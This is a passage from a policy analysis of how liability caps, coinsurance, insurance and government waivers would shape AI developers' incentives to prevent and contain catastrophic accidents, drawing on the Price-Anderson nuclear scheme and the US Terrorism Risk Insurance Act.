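The US nuclear industry is the main precedent for such caps. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes liability limits as crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, and reports that the industry still considers them necessary for building new reactors. Critics call the limits an unjustified subsidy, because the companies don't pay the full cost of their worst possible accidents. The precedent is weak evidence that the leading AI companies need a cap to attract investment. Investors gave Anthropic $141bn without a statutory cap on its liability, though they may have thought a catastrophe unlikely or expected the government to step in.

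Insurability is a better reason for a cap. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one. It recommends setting the cap well above what developers are expected to be able to pay and requiring them to insure the difference. Since insolvency limits liability anyway, a cap at that level does not weaken deterrence, and the insurance covers losses beyond what developers could pay themselves.

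Coinsurance would make this recommendation easier to follow, because the developer owes only a fraction of the loss. A cap of $20.9bn would keep a 10% share in force until the loss reached $200bn. To cover the full $20.9bn, the developer with $15bn would need $5.9bn of insurance, which is well within the $20bn that Trout considers the limit of commercial insurability but about twenty times OpenAI's reported cover. While the insurer was paying, the developer's own marginal share would be zero, so its incentive would have to come from the premium and the insurer's supervision.

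The same paper argues that a cap much above $200bn would reduce activity, for example through fewer or smaller training runs, without making developers more careful. That reduction might be good, since a developer shouldn't start a training run that is worth less than the harm it is expected to cause. The argument for avoiding the reduction depends on how much the public benefits from AI development in ways developers can't charge for, which nobody has measured.

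A cap could also keep the developer in business while its engineers, who know the system causing the damage, may be needed to contain the accident. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, adds that a developer might be close to an important safety discovery when it fails, and that less scrupulous or foreign competitors might acquire its staff and assets. These are real concerns, but courts often let a bankrupt company keep operating while it reorganises its debts, and a government could pay the engineers directly during an emergency. The government could also let the developer pay over several years, which would protect its cash without reducing what it owes.

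### Dollars or company value, events or years

Countries differ in whether they cap a nuclear operator's liability. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists fixed limits of 1bn Canadian dollars for a power reactor in Canada and €700m in France. Germany and Japan set no limit on liability but require operators to guarantee only €2.5bn and ¥120bn (less than $1bn) respectively. The 2011 Fukushima disaster showed that unlimited liability can mean little in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, damages to the public have exceeded $90bn, and the Japanese government had to intervene financially.

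A fixed-dollar cap is easy to draft and to insure, but it must be adjusted for inflation, and it treats very different companies alike. A $10bn cap is half the value of a $20bn developer and about 1% of Anthropic's. The law could instead cap each developer's payment at 10% of its value, while keeping the usual deductible and 10% share of losses above it.

| Developer | Cap | Loss at which its bill stops growing |
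|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, valued at $965bn | $96.5bn | $956bn |
| OpenAI, valued at $852bn | $85.2bn | $843bn |
| A developer valued at $20bn | $2bn | $11bn |

This cap reflects what each company can afford but ignores how much damage it could cause. The smallest developer in the table would have no financial reason to contain an accident once losses passed $11bn, even though its model might do as much damage as a larger company's. The law would have to use a valuation from before the accident, since the share price would collapse afterwards. It would also have to count the value of the whole corporate group, or a rich company could put its riskiest models in a subsidiary worth very little.

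The choice between a cap per event and a cap per year matters most after a first accident. If a developer reaches a $10bn yearly cap in January, it pays nothing for any further accident until the next year, and so loses its incentive for prevention as well as containment. A cap per event makes it pay the deductible again. Mexico combines the two for nuclear operators, with a limit of 100m pesos for one incident and 195m for successive incidents at the same installation within twelve months. Insurers can be stricter. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, applies its $500m limit to each site for life, so any payment leaves less cover for later accidents. (TRIA's $100bn limit applies to the losses of the whole programme in a year, not to one company's bill.)

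A cap per event gives the developer a reason to argue that separate accidents were one. Under the flat schedule with a $10bn cap, two $60bn accidents would cost it $13.8bn, while a single $120bn accident would cost $10bn. The $3.8bn difference is about four times what it would be without the cap. How accidents are counted can matter just as much to victims. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a US accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8bn instead of about $16.3bn.

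### What a nuclear operator pays of the next dollar

The Price-Anderson scheme requires $500m of private insurance for each reactor site, however many reactors it has. The industry pays for losses above that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, each liable for up to about $158m per accident. This makes the industry layer about $15bn, rather than the $13bn that Trout and colleagues give. The two layers total $15.5bn, or $16.3bn with a 5% surcharge that the government can add when claims exceed the available money. Congress decides whether anyone pays for losses beyond that.

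For an operator with one reactor, the marginal share is therefore:

- zero for the first $500m, which its insurer pays;
- 1/95, or just over one cent per dollar, while the industry is paying;
- zero once the industry layer is used up.

A $10bn accident would cost this operator $100m, the same as it would cost the owner of any other single reactor. A company that owned ten of the 95 reactors would pay about 10.5 cents of each further dollar. That is roughly the same share as the developer pays in the running example, but the company would pay it no matter whose reactor had the accident.

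One cent per dollar is a very weak incentive, but a nuclear operator has other reasons to contain an accident. An accident damages the operator's own reactor, whereas a developer's model may work as well after a disaster as before. Operators also monitor one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes how the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once went to a utility's board and the regulator after its warnings were ignored, which led to the removal of two senior executives. The industry layer is untested, because no US accident has gone beyond the first layer. Three Mile Island, the accident that led to the most claims, cost the insurers about $71m.

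The scheme deals with insolvency more thoroughly than the AI proposals do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2026), an operator must show every year that it could pay its contribution, for example with a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or accounts showing that it could raise the cash within three months. If it fails to pay, the regulator can pay on its behalf, take a claim on all its property and eventually revoke its licence. An operator owes at most about $24.7m per reactor per accident in any one year, so the full contribution takes more than six years to collect. A similar rule for AI could require each developer to guarantee $10.9bn, enough to keep a 10% share in force until the loss reached $100bn. That is about 8% of Anthropic's cash on hand, but the requirement could exclude a small developer from the market.

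Copying the industry layer would give AI developers a much larger marginal share than nuclear operators have, because there are fewer of them. If five developers contributed equally, each would pay twenty cents of every dollar in that layer. The developer at fault would have twice the incentive it has in the running example, but its four competitors would pay the other eighty cents for an accident they did not cause.

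### Making competitors pay what the developer cannot

Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability would charge the developer at fault first. In its simplest version, that developer pays until it has nothing left, and the other frontier companies pay the rest. Each company's contribution would depend on its risk, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman takes the idea partly from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

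The three arrangements create the incentive at different sizes of loss. The table shows how much of the next dollar of loss the company responsible for the accident pays, assuming that the developer under Friedman's rule can pay $15bn.

| Loss so far | Running example with $10bn cap | Nuclear operator with one reactor | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | 100 cents | Nothing | 100 cents |
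| $10bn | 10 cents | About 1 cent | 100 cents |
| $50bn | 10 cents | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100bn | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Friedman describes the developer's solvency as "a kind of deductible", and it has the same weakness. Once the loss passes $15bn, only the developer's competitors gain from stopping the damage, but they do not control the system. Friedman expects them to prepare for this by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and agreeing on common standards. These agreements could include a right to demand a shutdown, though a company might hesitate to give its rivals that power.

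The competitors' money has limits too. A disaster bad enough to bankrupt one frontier company could scare investors away from all of them, leaving the others with less money when their contributions came due. Friedman also considers making competitors contribute earlier, once damages pass a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the responsible company could pay. This might save that company from bankruptcy, but its full incentive to prevent harm would end sooner. To offset this, Friedman suggests treating the competitors' payments as loans that the company must repay over time.

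Shared liability would cost competitors far less if it covered only the developer's unpaid coinsurance. In a $200bn accident caused by a developer with $15bn, Friedman's rule would leave the other companies owing $185bn. With a public backstop and a flat 10% share, they would owe $5.9bn, and the government would pay its usual 90% above the deductible. If the developer had to repay that $5.9bn from later profits, it would still bear ten cents of each further dollar of losses after its cash ran out, provided it expected to survive long enough to repay.

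## Whether the developer keeps the share it is given

A developer that can afford its share of a loss may still not expect to pay it. It can insure the share or count on the government to forgive it. Some of the harm may never be included in the loss that is billed, and after a large enough disaster there might be nobody left to collect payment.

### Selling the share to an insurer

In the running example, the developer's 10% share of the loss above the deductible is $4.9bn. An insurer that took over the whole share would expect to pay $49m a year. If it charged a flat premium, the developer would have the same incentives as with the deductible alone, because the insurer would keep all of the $20m a year saved by cutting the loss from $50bn to $30bn.

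If the insurer could see the containment measure and price it correctly, the premium would fall from $49m to $29m. The developer would then save $20m a year, exactly as it would without insurance. More generally, suppose the developer insures a fraction *q* of its share, and the premium reflects a fraction *m* of any change in the insurer's expected payout. The developer's effective share of each further dollar is:

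> *c* × (1 − *q* + *m* × *q*)

| How the developer insures its 10% share | Effective share | Yearly value to it of cutting the loss to $30bn |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 10% | $20m |
| All of it, at a flat premium | 0% | Nothing |
| All of it, at a premium that reflects half of any improvement | 5% | $10m |
| All of it, at a premium that reflects every improvement | 10% | $20m |
| Half of it, at a flat premium | 5% | $10m |

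In the worst case of Xu and colleagues' model of AI providers, a provider with full insurance and no liability of its own spends as little as it can on safety.

The formula applies to precautions the developer takes before the insurer sets the premium. Once an accident has begun, *m* is close to zero. If the damage grows by $5bn a day, each day of delay costs the insurer $500m and a fully insured developer nothing. The insurer would therefore want the right to order a shutdown, or to refuse the claim if the developer had ignored an alarm. Refusing the claim could lead to a long court case about what the staff on call knew.

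Even a perfectly informed insurer would have no stronger reason to insist on containment than an uninsured developer would have, because the insurer too would pay only ten cents of each additional dollar of loss.

### How much cover insurers sell

For now, developers could pass very little of their share on to insurers. CSIS reports that specialist AI insurers cover each customer for at most $25m to $50m. Even OpenAI's reported $300m of coverage, which the broker Aon arranged, is less than a third of the deductible in the running example, so it would run out before the coinsurance share began.

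Trout asked insurers what would happen if the law made developers insure against catastrophes. A few large insurers might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit, but cover much above $500m would probably be unavailable. At those prices, $500m of cover would cost $30m to $50m a year. If an accident large enough to use up that cover had a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer would expect to pay only $5m a year for such accidents, so a developer with plenty of cash would have little reason to buy.

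Anthropic has also warned investors in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary business policies, which mainly affects companies that use AI. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, and that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies.

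*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and finds a less uniform picture. Some insurers now advertise cover for particular faults, such as a model whose accuracy declines over time, while others exclude AI altogether. The comparison relies mostly on public statements, so it shows what insurers say they cover, not what they would pay. The paper singles out the failure of a model that many businesses share as a new problem. A backstop is meant for this kind of loss, so private cover for a developer's share of it may be slow to appear.

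The backstop could itself speed this up by helping to create a market in which developers pass their share of the loss to insurers. If the government paid 90% of losses above the deductible and capped the developer's payment at $10bn, an insurer that took over the coinsurance share could never owe more than $9bn for one accident, which is well within Trout's $20bn limit.

### Whether insurers make their customers more careful

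Resale would do less harm if insurers were good at making developers careful. According to Trout's 2025 article, insurance reduces harm in some industries and increases it in others, depending on how careless customers would have been without it and how much effort the insurer puts into changing their behaviour.

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution insurance. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. Trout's explanation is that an insurer can wait for claims data on small losses but studies catastrophic risks beforehand, because one catastrophe might ruin it. People in the industry also told Trout that policies above about $100m get disproportionate attention.

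Insurers have sometimes judged rare accidents well. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. But nuclear insurers already covered operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so being able to price a risk did not mean they could prevent it.

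Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurers' record, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones, but argues that crude premiums still help. A premium based on a company's size and the scale of its deployments would discourage it from running risky systems as widely. That may prevent some accidents, but it would not reward the developer for building a better shutdown tool. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified security tests of frontier models. The scores would help an insurer judge what a model could do, but not how quickly its developer would stop it.

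Trout would prefer to make the leading developers buy at least about $2bn of catastrophe cover, in the hope that they form a mutual to provide it. Under this policy, they could not use a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the business that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, according to CSIS. Trout objects that a captive is not independent enough to supervise its owner. A captive is less of a problem for coinsurance, because the developer's corporate group still bears whatever the captive pays. The group passes on the share only if the captive buys reinsurance, as captives often do.

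### Requiring part of the share to stay uninsured

A statute could require developers to leave part of their share uninsured. If half of the 10% had to stay uninsured, the developer would pay at least five cents of each further dollar of loss, even during an accident. That may be too little, since in the earlier example of containment spending, a developer with a 5% share spent $2m a year, while one with a 10% share spent $12m. To keep ten cents uninsured, the legislature would have to raise the share to 20% and still require half to stay uninsured, or ban insurance of the share altogether.

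The rule works best for companies that could pay without insurance. An uninsured 5% of a $200bn loss is about $10bn, which Anthropic could pay from its cash but a small developer could not. If the small developer had bought insurance, the insurer would have paid, and the developer would at least have faced a premium beforehand. A government might therefore limit insurance for the richest developers and require it for the others. (Insurers under TRIA can similarly reinsure their own share of terrorism losses.)

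A ban on passing on the developer's share of the loss would be hard to enforce. The developer could buy a financial contract that paid out after an AI disaster, or persuade a business partner to reimburse it. The ban would have to cover any arrangement that shifted the loss, without prohibiting ordinary commercial contracts.

### When the government may forgive the bill

A company that considers itself indispensable may expect the government to waive its share. Trout says such a rescue requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and a government that regards the industry as critical. Trout thinks AI meets the first condition until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about. The second looks increasingly likely to be met, because US administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital to the economy and national security.

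If the developer sees a one in five chance that the government will waive its share, a 10% share has the effect of an 8% share. The incentive is weaker still if the chance of a waiver grows with the damage. Suppose the developer expects the government to cancel its whole bill with a probability of 20% after a $50bn accident and 60% after a $100bn one. Its bill would be $5.9bn for the smaller accident and $10.9bn for the larger, but its expected payment would fall from $4.7bn to $4.4bn even though the damage doubled.

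The government might also respond to a disaster with harsh regulation instead of a rescue. Trout argues that the more a developer expects such a backlash, the less it can count on a bailout. Coinsurance makes a rescue less tempting too, because the developer owes much less. A $5.9bn bill is about 4.5% of Anthropic's cash on hand, so the government could collect it without endangering the company.

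Collateral would make a waiver harder. Suppose the developer had to deposit government securities worth $10.9bn, its full bill for a $100bn loss. It would get back whatever was left after it paid its share, so each extra dollar of damage would still cost it ten cents. To waive the bill, the government would have to hand back money it already held while victims were waiting for compensation.

If the deposited securities earned six percentage points less than the developer's other investments, a $10.9bn deposit would cost about $650m a year, eleven times the $59m that the developer expects to pay in damages in the running example. The cost would be lower for Anthropic, which already holds far more than $10.9bn in cash, but the company could no longer spend the deposited money on computing power. A bank guarantee would tie up less money, though the bank might refuse to renew it if the developer's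 finances worsened.

A legislature could also limit officials' power to waive the payment. The law might let them postpone it but not cancel it, or require them to take shares in the company if it couldn't pay in cash. Shareholders would then still lose something when the damage grew. But the legislature could repeal the limit after a disaster, perhaps within days. The government could also collect the payment and then award the company a generous contract, which would have much the same effect as a waiver.

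### Harm that never reaches the bill

A 10% share has the effect of a 5% share if the law allows compensation for only half of the harm. After an accident that did $50bn of harm, the developer would then pay $3.4bn instead of $5.9bn.

Contracts let developers avoid paying for some of the harm. OpenAI's standard terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its total liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that paid $100,000 a year and lost $10m could recover at most 1% of its loss. Other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims, and even large companies accept them because they have few other suppliers. People who have no contract with the developer can still sue it, but they may sue the company that used the model instead.

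Courts also struggle with harm that is spread thinly over many people or has no clear chain of causes. Trout thinks developers would probably escape liability for many of the harms that arise when AI agents from different companies interact, because nobody could show which company was responsible. Other harm takes many years to appear. People who worked with asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought costly lawsuits decades later. A developer that no longer exists when such claims arrive can't pay its copayment.

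A developer can also reduce what it owes by hiding evidence. With a 10% share, keeping $1bn of valid claims out of court saves it $100m, the same as preventing $1bn of compensable damage. Trout describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where insurers' lawyers stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then has less chance to learn from the attack. Trout proposes disclosure laws and liability without proof of fault, which would leave less to gain from hiding mistakes.

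If victims can claim for only half of the harm, a government could double the developer's share to 20%. That would restore the average incentive but distribute it badly across types of harm. The developer would save $200m by preventing $1bn of harm that victims could claim for, and nothing by preventing $1bn of harm that they could not.

Scheduled damages would deal with this more directly. A statute could set an amount in advance for each death, each stolen medical record or each day a hospital had to close, whether or not anyone could prove a financial loss. If the schedule added $20bn to the $25bn of damages in the example, the developer would owe $5.4bn. The government could use the scheduled amounts only to calculate the developer's payment, so it would not have to pay 90% of them itself.

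Workers' compensation is a partial precedent. In the 1910s, US states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, usually at rates set by law. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' inspectors and engineers worked with employers, although other changes in industry may explain some of the decline. Workplace injuries were common, so legislators knew which ones to list, but an AI schedule would have to anticipate accidents that have never happened. The developer would still pay nothing for any harm missing from the schedule, and if the amount for a death were too low, it would spend too little on preventing deaths.

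These reductions multiply. Suppose the law counts half of the harm, the developer expects a one in five chance of a waiver, and it has insured half of its share at a premium that reflects half of any improvement. Its 10% share is then effectively 3% of the harm. In the earlier example, a developer with a share below 4% spent nothing on containment.

### Disasters with nobody left to collect

Some experts believe that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. No court or government would then be left to make the developer pay, so it would make no difference whether the developer's share was 1% or 50%. The share also loses its effect in survivable disasters that cost far more than the developer owns.

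Suppose a developer with $131bn has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $16 trillion, as much as COVID-19 cost the United States. The expected harm is $1.6bn a year, more than three times that of the $50bn accident in the running example. A 10% share of the loss would be $1.6 trillion, but the developer can lose only its $131bn, so its expected payment is about $13m a year. That is less than one cent per dollar of expected harm, and raising the share would not increase the payment.

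Trout argues that smaller catastrophes and existential ones are correlated, so a developer that works to prevent the smaller ones should also reduce existential risk. This is plausible for a tool that stops an AI system from escaping its developer's control, whatever the system might have done next. It is less plausible for misuse, since a developer could become very good at preventing software failures without making it harder to design a biological weapon with its model.

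Collateral has the same limit as the developer's other assets, because the government can seize no more than the developer has deposited. The government could seize part of the deposit before any disaster, for instance when a developer skips a required safety test. This would work as a fine, and regulators would have to know which precautions to require. Trout's advance fee would also apply to disasters with losses larger than the deposit, if somebody could estimate their probability.

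## How the US terrorism insurance programme splits losses, and what it shows

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), an insurer facing claims from a terrorist attack pays a deductible and then 20% of its further losses, and the federal government pays the other 80%. The Act shows that a legislature can adopt coinsurance above a deductible and raise insurers' share over time. It is much weaker evidence about how coinsurance affects the care people take, because insurers don't carry out the attacks and the government has never had to pay.

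### From the attack to the federal payment

TRIA applies to commercial property and casualty insurance, which covers losses such as damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers. Every insurer that sells this insurance must take part in the programme and offer customers terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, though customers can usually decline it.

Before any federal money is available, the Secretary of the Treasury must certify the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The statute, reprinted in the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), requires that the act be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. Its perpetrators must have wanted to coerce the public or influence the government, and insured losses must exceed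 $5m. No court can review the decision. *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, a Congressional Research Service report (Webel, 2022), gives the example of the 2013 Boston bombing. The president called it an act of terror, but losses under eligible policies did not reach $5m.

An AI accident would normally fail the test of intent, and even a deliberate attack might fail another test. Naamane (2025) explains in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a statement from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that TRIA can cover cyber insurance policies but that many cyberattacks would be hard to certify. For example, a data theft may endanger nobody, a ransomware gang may only want money, and the damaged server may be abroad. A biological attack planned with AI could meet the definition and still fall largely outside the programme, because TRIA shares only the losses that insurers cover.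 Webel reports that most eligible policies, apart from workers' compensation, contain exclusions that would probably apply to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. An AI backstop would therefore need its own definition of a covered event, based on what the system did rather than on anyone's intent.

The government also pays nothing unless certified attacks cause more than $200m of insured losses across the industry in a year. A small insurer's share of its own losses can therefore fall sharply when the industry total passes this trigger. Suppose an insurer that earned $50m in eligible premiums has $60m of terrorism claims. If the industry's losses come to $190m, the insurer pays all $60m. If they come to $210m, it pays $20m, made up of a $10m deductible and a fifth of the other $50m. It would therefore save $40m if the attack did $20m more damage to other insurers' customers. An insurer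 can't bring about that extra damage, but an AI developer under a similar trigger might be able to increase the total losses.

An insurer's deductible is 20% of the eligible premiums it earned in the previous year. Take a larger insurer, which earned $10bn in premiums and has $7bn of claims from one attack:

- it pays the first $2bn in full;
- it pays 20% of the remaining $5bn, or $1bn;
- the government pays the other $4bn.

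The insurer's marginal share is 20 cents, twice the developer's in the running example.

Because the deductible depends on premiums, Congress did not have to choose one dollar figure for companies of very different sizes. An AI statute could similarly set the deductible at 20% of revenue, which would be $2bn for a developer with $10bn of revenue. TRIA also treats an insurer and its affiliates as one company, and counts a 25% voting stake as control, so a large insurer can't shrink its deductible by writing risky policies through a small subsidiary. An AI statute could apply the same rule to developers and their affiliates.

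The deductible applies to a calendar year, not to each attack. If the insurer with $7bn of claims had another $3bn from a second attack in the same year, it would pay only $600m of the additional claims. If the second attack came the following January, with premiums unchanged, a new deductible would apply and the insurer would pay $2.2bn. An annual deductible for AI developers would weaken their incentive to prevent another accident after a first one, much as an annual cap would.

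Once total insured losses for the year pass $100bn, the government and every insurer that has met its deductible stop paying. The Treasury decides how much each insurer owes, and policyholders are not paid the rest, although they bought cover. In the running example, the government pays everything above the developer's cap, whereas TRIA's limit protects taxpayers at the victims' expense.

### Surcharges and the next dollar

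For all but the largest attacks, the government must recover its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, a process called recoupment. Policyholders across the eligible lines of insurance pay the surcharge, including businesses that declined terrorism cover and those whose insurer had no claims.

How much the Treasury must recover depends on the aggregate retention amount, the loss that the industry and its customers should absorb before taxpayers do. The Department of the Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) sets it at about $58.7bn for 2026. This is 20% of the industry's eligible premiums, which averaged $293bn a year from 2022 to 2024.

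Let *A* be the retention amount, *L* the year's insured losses and *N* the part that insurers pay themselves, through their deductibles and their 20% share. The mandatory recoupment amount is:

> *M* = (the smaller of *A* and *L*) − *N*

If *M* is positive, the Treasury must collect 140% of it. Webel's examples assume, for illustration, that insurers' deductibles add up to 30% of total losses. The real share would depend on which insurers the attack hit. Webel uses the 2022 retention amount, $42.7bn. The calculations below repeat his with the 2026 amount.

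| | $10bn attack | $50bn attack | $100bn attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $3bn | $15bn | $30bn |
| Insurers' 20% share | $1.4bn | $7bn | $14bn |
| Government's initial payment | $5.6bn | $28bn | $56bn |
| Surcharges the Treasury must collect | $7.8bn | $39.2bn | $20.5bn |
| Government's final position | Gains $2.2bn | Gains $11.2bn | Loses $35.5bn |

Under the 2022 amount, the Treasury would have had to collect $29bn after the $50bn attack and nothing after the $100bn one. Rising premiums have therefore moved about $20bn of the cost of a $100bn attack from taxpayers to policyholders over four years, without a vote in Congress.

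Eligible premiums came to $319bn in 2024, so collecting $39.2bn through surcharges over three years would add about 4% to the price of commercial insurance. The mandatory surcharge has no cap, but if the Treasury chooses to recover more than the mandatory amount, the optional surcharge can't exceed 3% of premiums a year.

The split of an additional dollar of claims is more surprising than the totals suggest. Suppose an insurer has used up its deductible and its claims rise by one more dollar. If the Treasury doesn't use its optional powers, the cost is ultimately split as follows.

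| Industry's insured losses that year | The insurer | Commercial policyholders, through surcharges | Government | Policyholders with unpaid claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200m | 100 cents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200m to $58.7bn | 20 cents | 112 cents | Gains 32 cents | Nothing |
| $58.7bn to $100bn | 20 cents | Save 28 cents | 108 cents | Nothing |
| Above $100bn | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 100 cents |

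Between $200m and $58.7bn, the government advances 80 cents and later collects 140% of that. Above $58.7bn, the insurer's extra 20 cents counts towards the retention amount, so the Treasury has to collect less from everyone else. (This holds while some mandatory recoupment remains, which under Webel's assumption is all the way to $100bn.)

The insurer pays 20 cents in both of the middle rows, so recoupment doesn't change its incentive. Recoupment mainly determines whether other businesses or taxpayers pay the remaining 80 cents. It doesn't reward care either. The Treasury may adjust the surcharge for rural areas, city centres and different lines of insurance, but the statute does not require it to consider what a policyholder has done to protect its building.

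Recoupment could do more to preserve incentives in an industry with only a few large firms. Suppose an AI backstop paid 90 cents of each further dollar of loss and recovered it from developers in proportion to their revenue. If a developer with 30% of the industry's revenue caused the accident, it would pay 27 cents of that plus its own 10, for a marginal share of 37 cents. With TRIA's 140% rule, its share would be about 48 cents. But a developer with 1% of the revenue would pay only about 11 cents for its own accident. If the surcharge fell on AI companies' customers, as TRIA's falls on policyholders, the developer at fault would still pay only its 10 cents directly.

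### Raising the share by steps

TRIA's first terms were generous to insurers. Congress tightened them until 2020, which more than doubled what the insurer with $10bn of premiums and $7bn of claims would pay.

| Year | Deductible, as a share of premiums | Insurers' share above the deductible | The insurer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% | 10% | $1.33bn |
| 2005 | 15% | 10% | $2.05bn |
| 2007 | 20% | 15% | $2.75bn |
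| 2020 | 20% | 20% | $3bn |

The other terms moved in the same direction. The industry-wide trigger rose from $50m in 2006, when Congress introduced it, to $200m in 2020. The retention amount started at $10bn. Mandatory surcharges originally recovered only what the government had paid, then 133% of it under the 2007 renewal and 140% under the 2015 renewal. Webel explains that the 133% figure let the Congressional Budget Office count the 2007 renewal as costing nothing. At 140%, the programme reduces the deficit on paper.

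Congress wrote most of these steps into law in advance. The original act contained the first increases in the deductible. The 2015 renewal raised insurers' share by one percentage point a year from 2016 until it reached 20%. A broker and an industry association told GAO that insurers had been able to adjust because the changes were gradual and expected.

Customers bought more terrorism cover even as the programme's terms tightened. Among clients of the insurance broker Marsh, 27% bought it in 2003 and 58% in 2005, while the deductible more than doubled. The figure has stayed near 60% since. The price also fell, from over 7% of a typical property premium in 2003 to around 3% a decade later. This must be partly because there was no large attack, so the figures can't show that insurers would accept a share of any size. Most insurers GAO surveyed for a 2014 report said that a higher deductible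 or percentage share could lead them to offer less cover or charge more for it. They also expected closer scrutiny from rating agencies.

The steps stopped in 2020. The 2019 renewal changed little except the dates, and the 2026 renewal has followed the same pattern. In January 2026 Representative John Rose of Tennessee proposed cutting the federal share to 75% and then by one percentage point a year to 70%, which would have increased insurers' share to 30%. His amendment would also have raised the trigger to $250m, renewed the programme for only five years and ordered a study of an annual fee for insurers. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 49 votes to 2. Hermann infers in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, an article for actuaries, that reducing taxpayers' exposure is not currently a priority in the House.

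The House then passed its own renewal by 373 votes to 15 on 29 June (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed a different bill by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). On 8 December the House passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act, which extends the programme to 2034. That night it was on its way to President Trump for signature (Hemenway, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, 2026). If he does not sign it, the programme still runs to the end of 2027.

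The Senate and House bills to extend the programme both kept the deductible and the 80/20 split of losses between the government and insurers. As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) changed only the end date and the deadlines for collecting surcharges. The bill that left the House committee would also have raised the certification threshold from $5m to $10m from 2029 and given the Treasury 90 days to decide whether to certify an attack.

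Under the recoupment rules, raising insurers' share of losses does little to protect taxpayers, although Rose presented the amendment as a way to do so. GAO tested this for its 2014 report with a hypothetical $50bn attack, when the retention amount was $27.5bn. Raising that amount to $35bn cut the federal cost from $23bn to $15bn. Raising insurers' percentage made no observable difference, because surcharges already covered whatever insurers did not pay, up to the retention amount.

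Because of the 140% rule, raising insurers' share of losses above their deductibles can cost the government money. If that share were 30% and Webel's other assumptions were unchanged, the government would initially pay $24.5bn after a $50bn attack instead of $28bn. But it would collect less in surcharges, so its final gain would fall from $11.2bn to $9.8bn. In a $100bn attack, its loss would grow from $35.5bn to $38.3bn. The taxpayer benefits from Rose's change only if the Treasury fails to collect the surcharges or if the 30% share makes someone more careful.

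An AI backstop that copied TRIA's recoupment rules would have the same quirk, so a legislature that judged the developer's share by its effect on the federal budget might see no reason to raise it. But a higher share would give the developer more at stake in each further dollar of loss. TRIA's history also suggests putting any planned increases, with their dates, into the first statute, because a Congress that starts at 10% and means to reconsider later may find, as Rose did, that very few members want to reopen the question.

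### Who holds the 20%

Terrorists choose the target and the weapon. An insurer that pays 20% of the damage can affect it only indirectly, by charging less for a well-protected building or by not insuring too many buildings on the same street. Webel reports that insurers do try to limit how much they cover in likely target areas. Once an attack has begun, an insurer can't stop it the way a developer can switch off its own system. We therefore can't tell from TRIA whether a 20% share would lead a developer to spend more on containment, and the same percentage could have a much larger effect on a company that controls the hazard.

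Insurers do control how much risk they concentrate in one place, but the free federal share gives them less reason to limit it. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan made this argument early in the programme's life, in *Looking Beyond TRIA* (2006). They found that some very large insurers could collect premiums for terrorism cover while being responsible for only a small part of the claims. Other policyholders and taxpayers would pay the rest.

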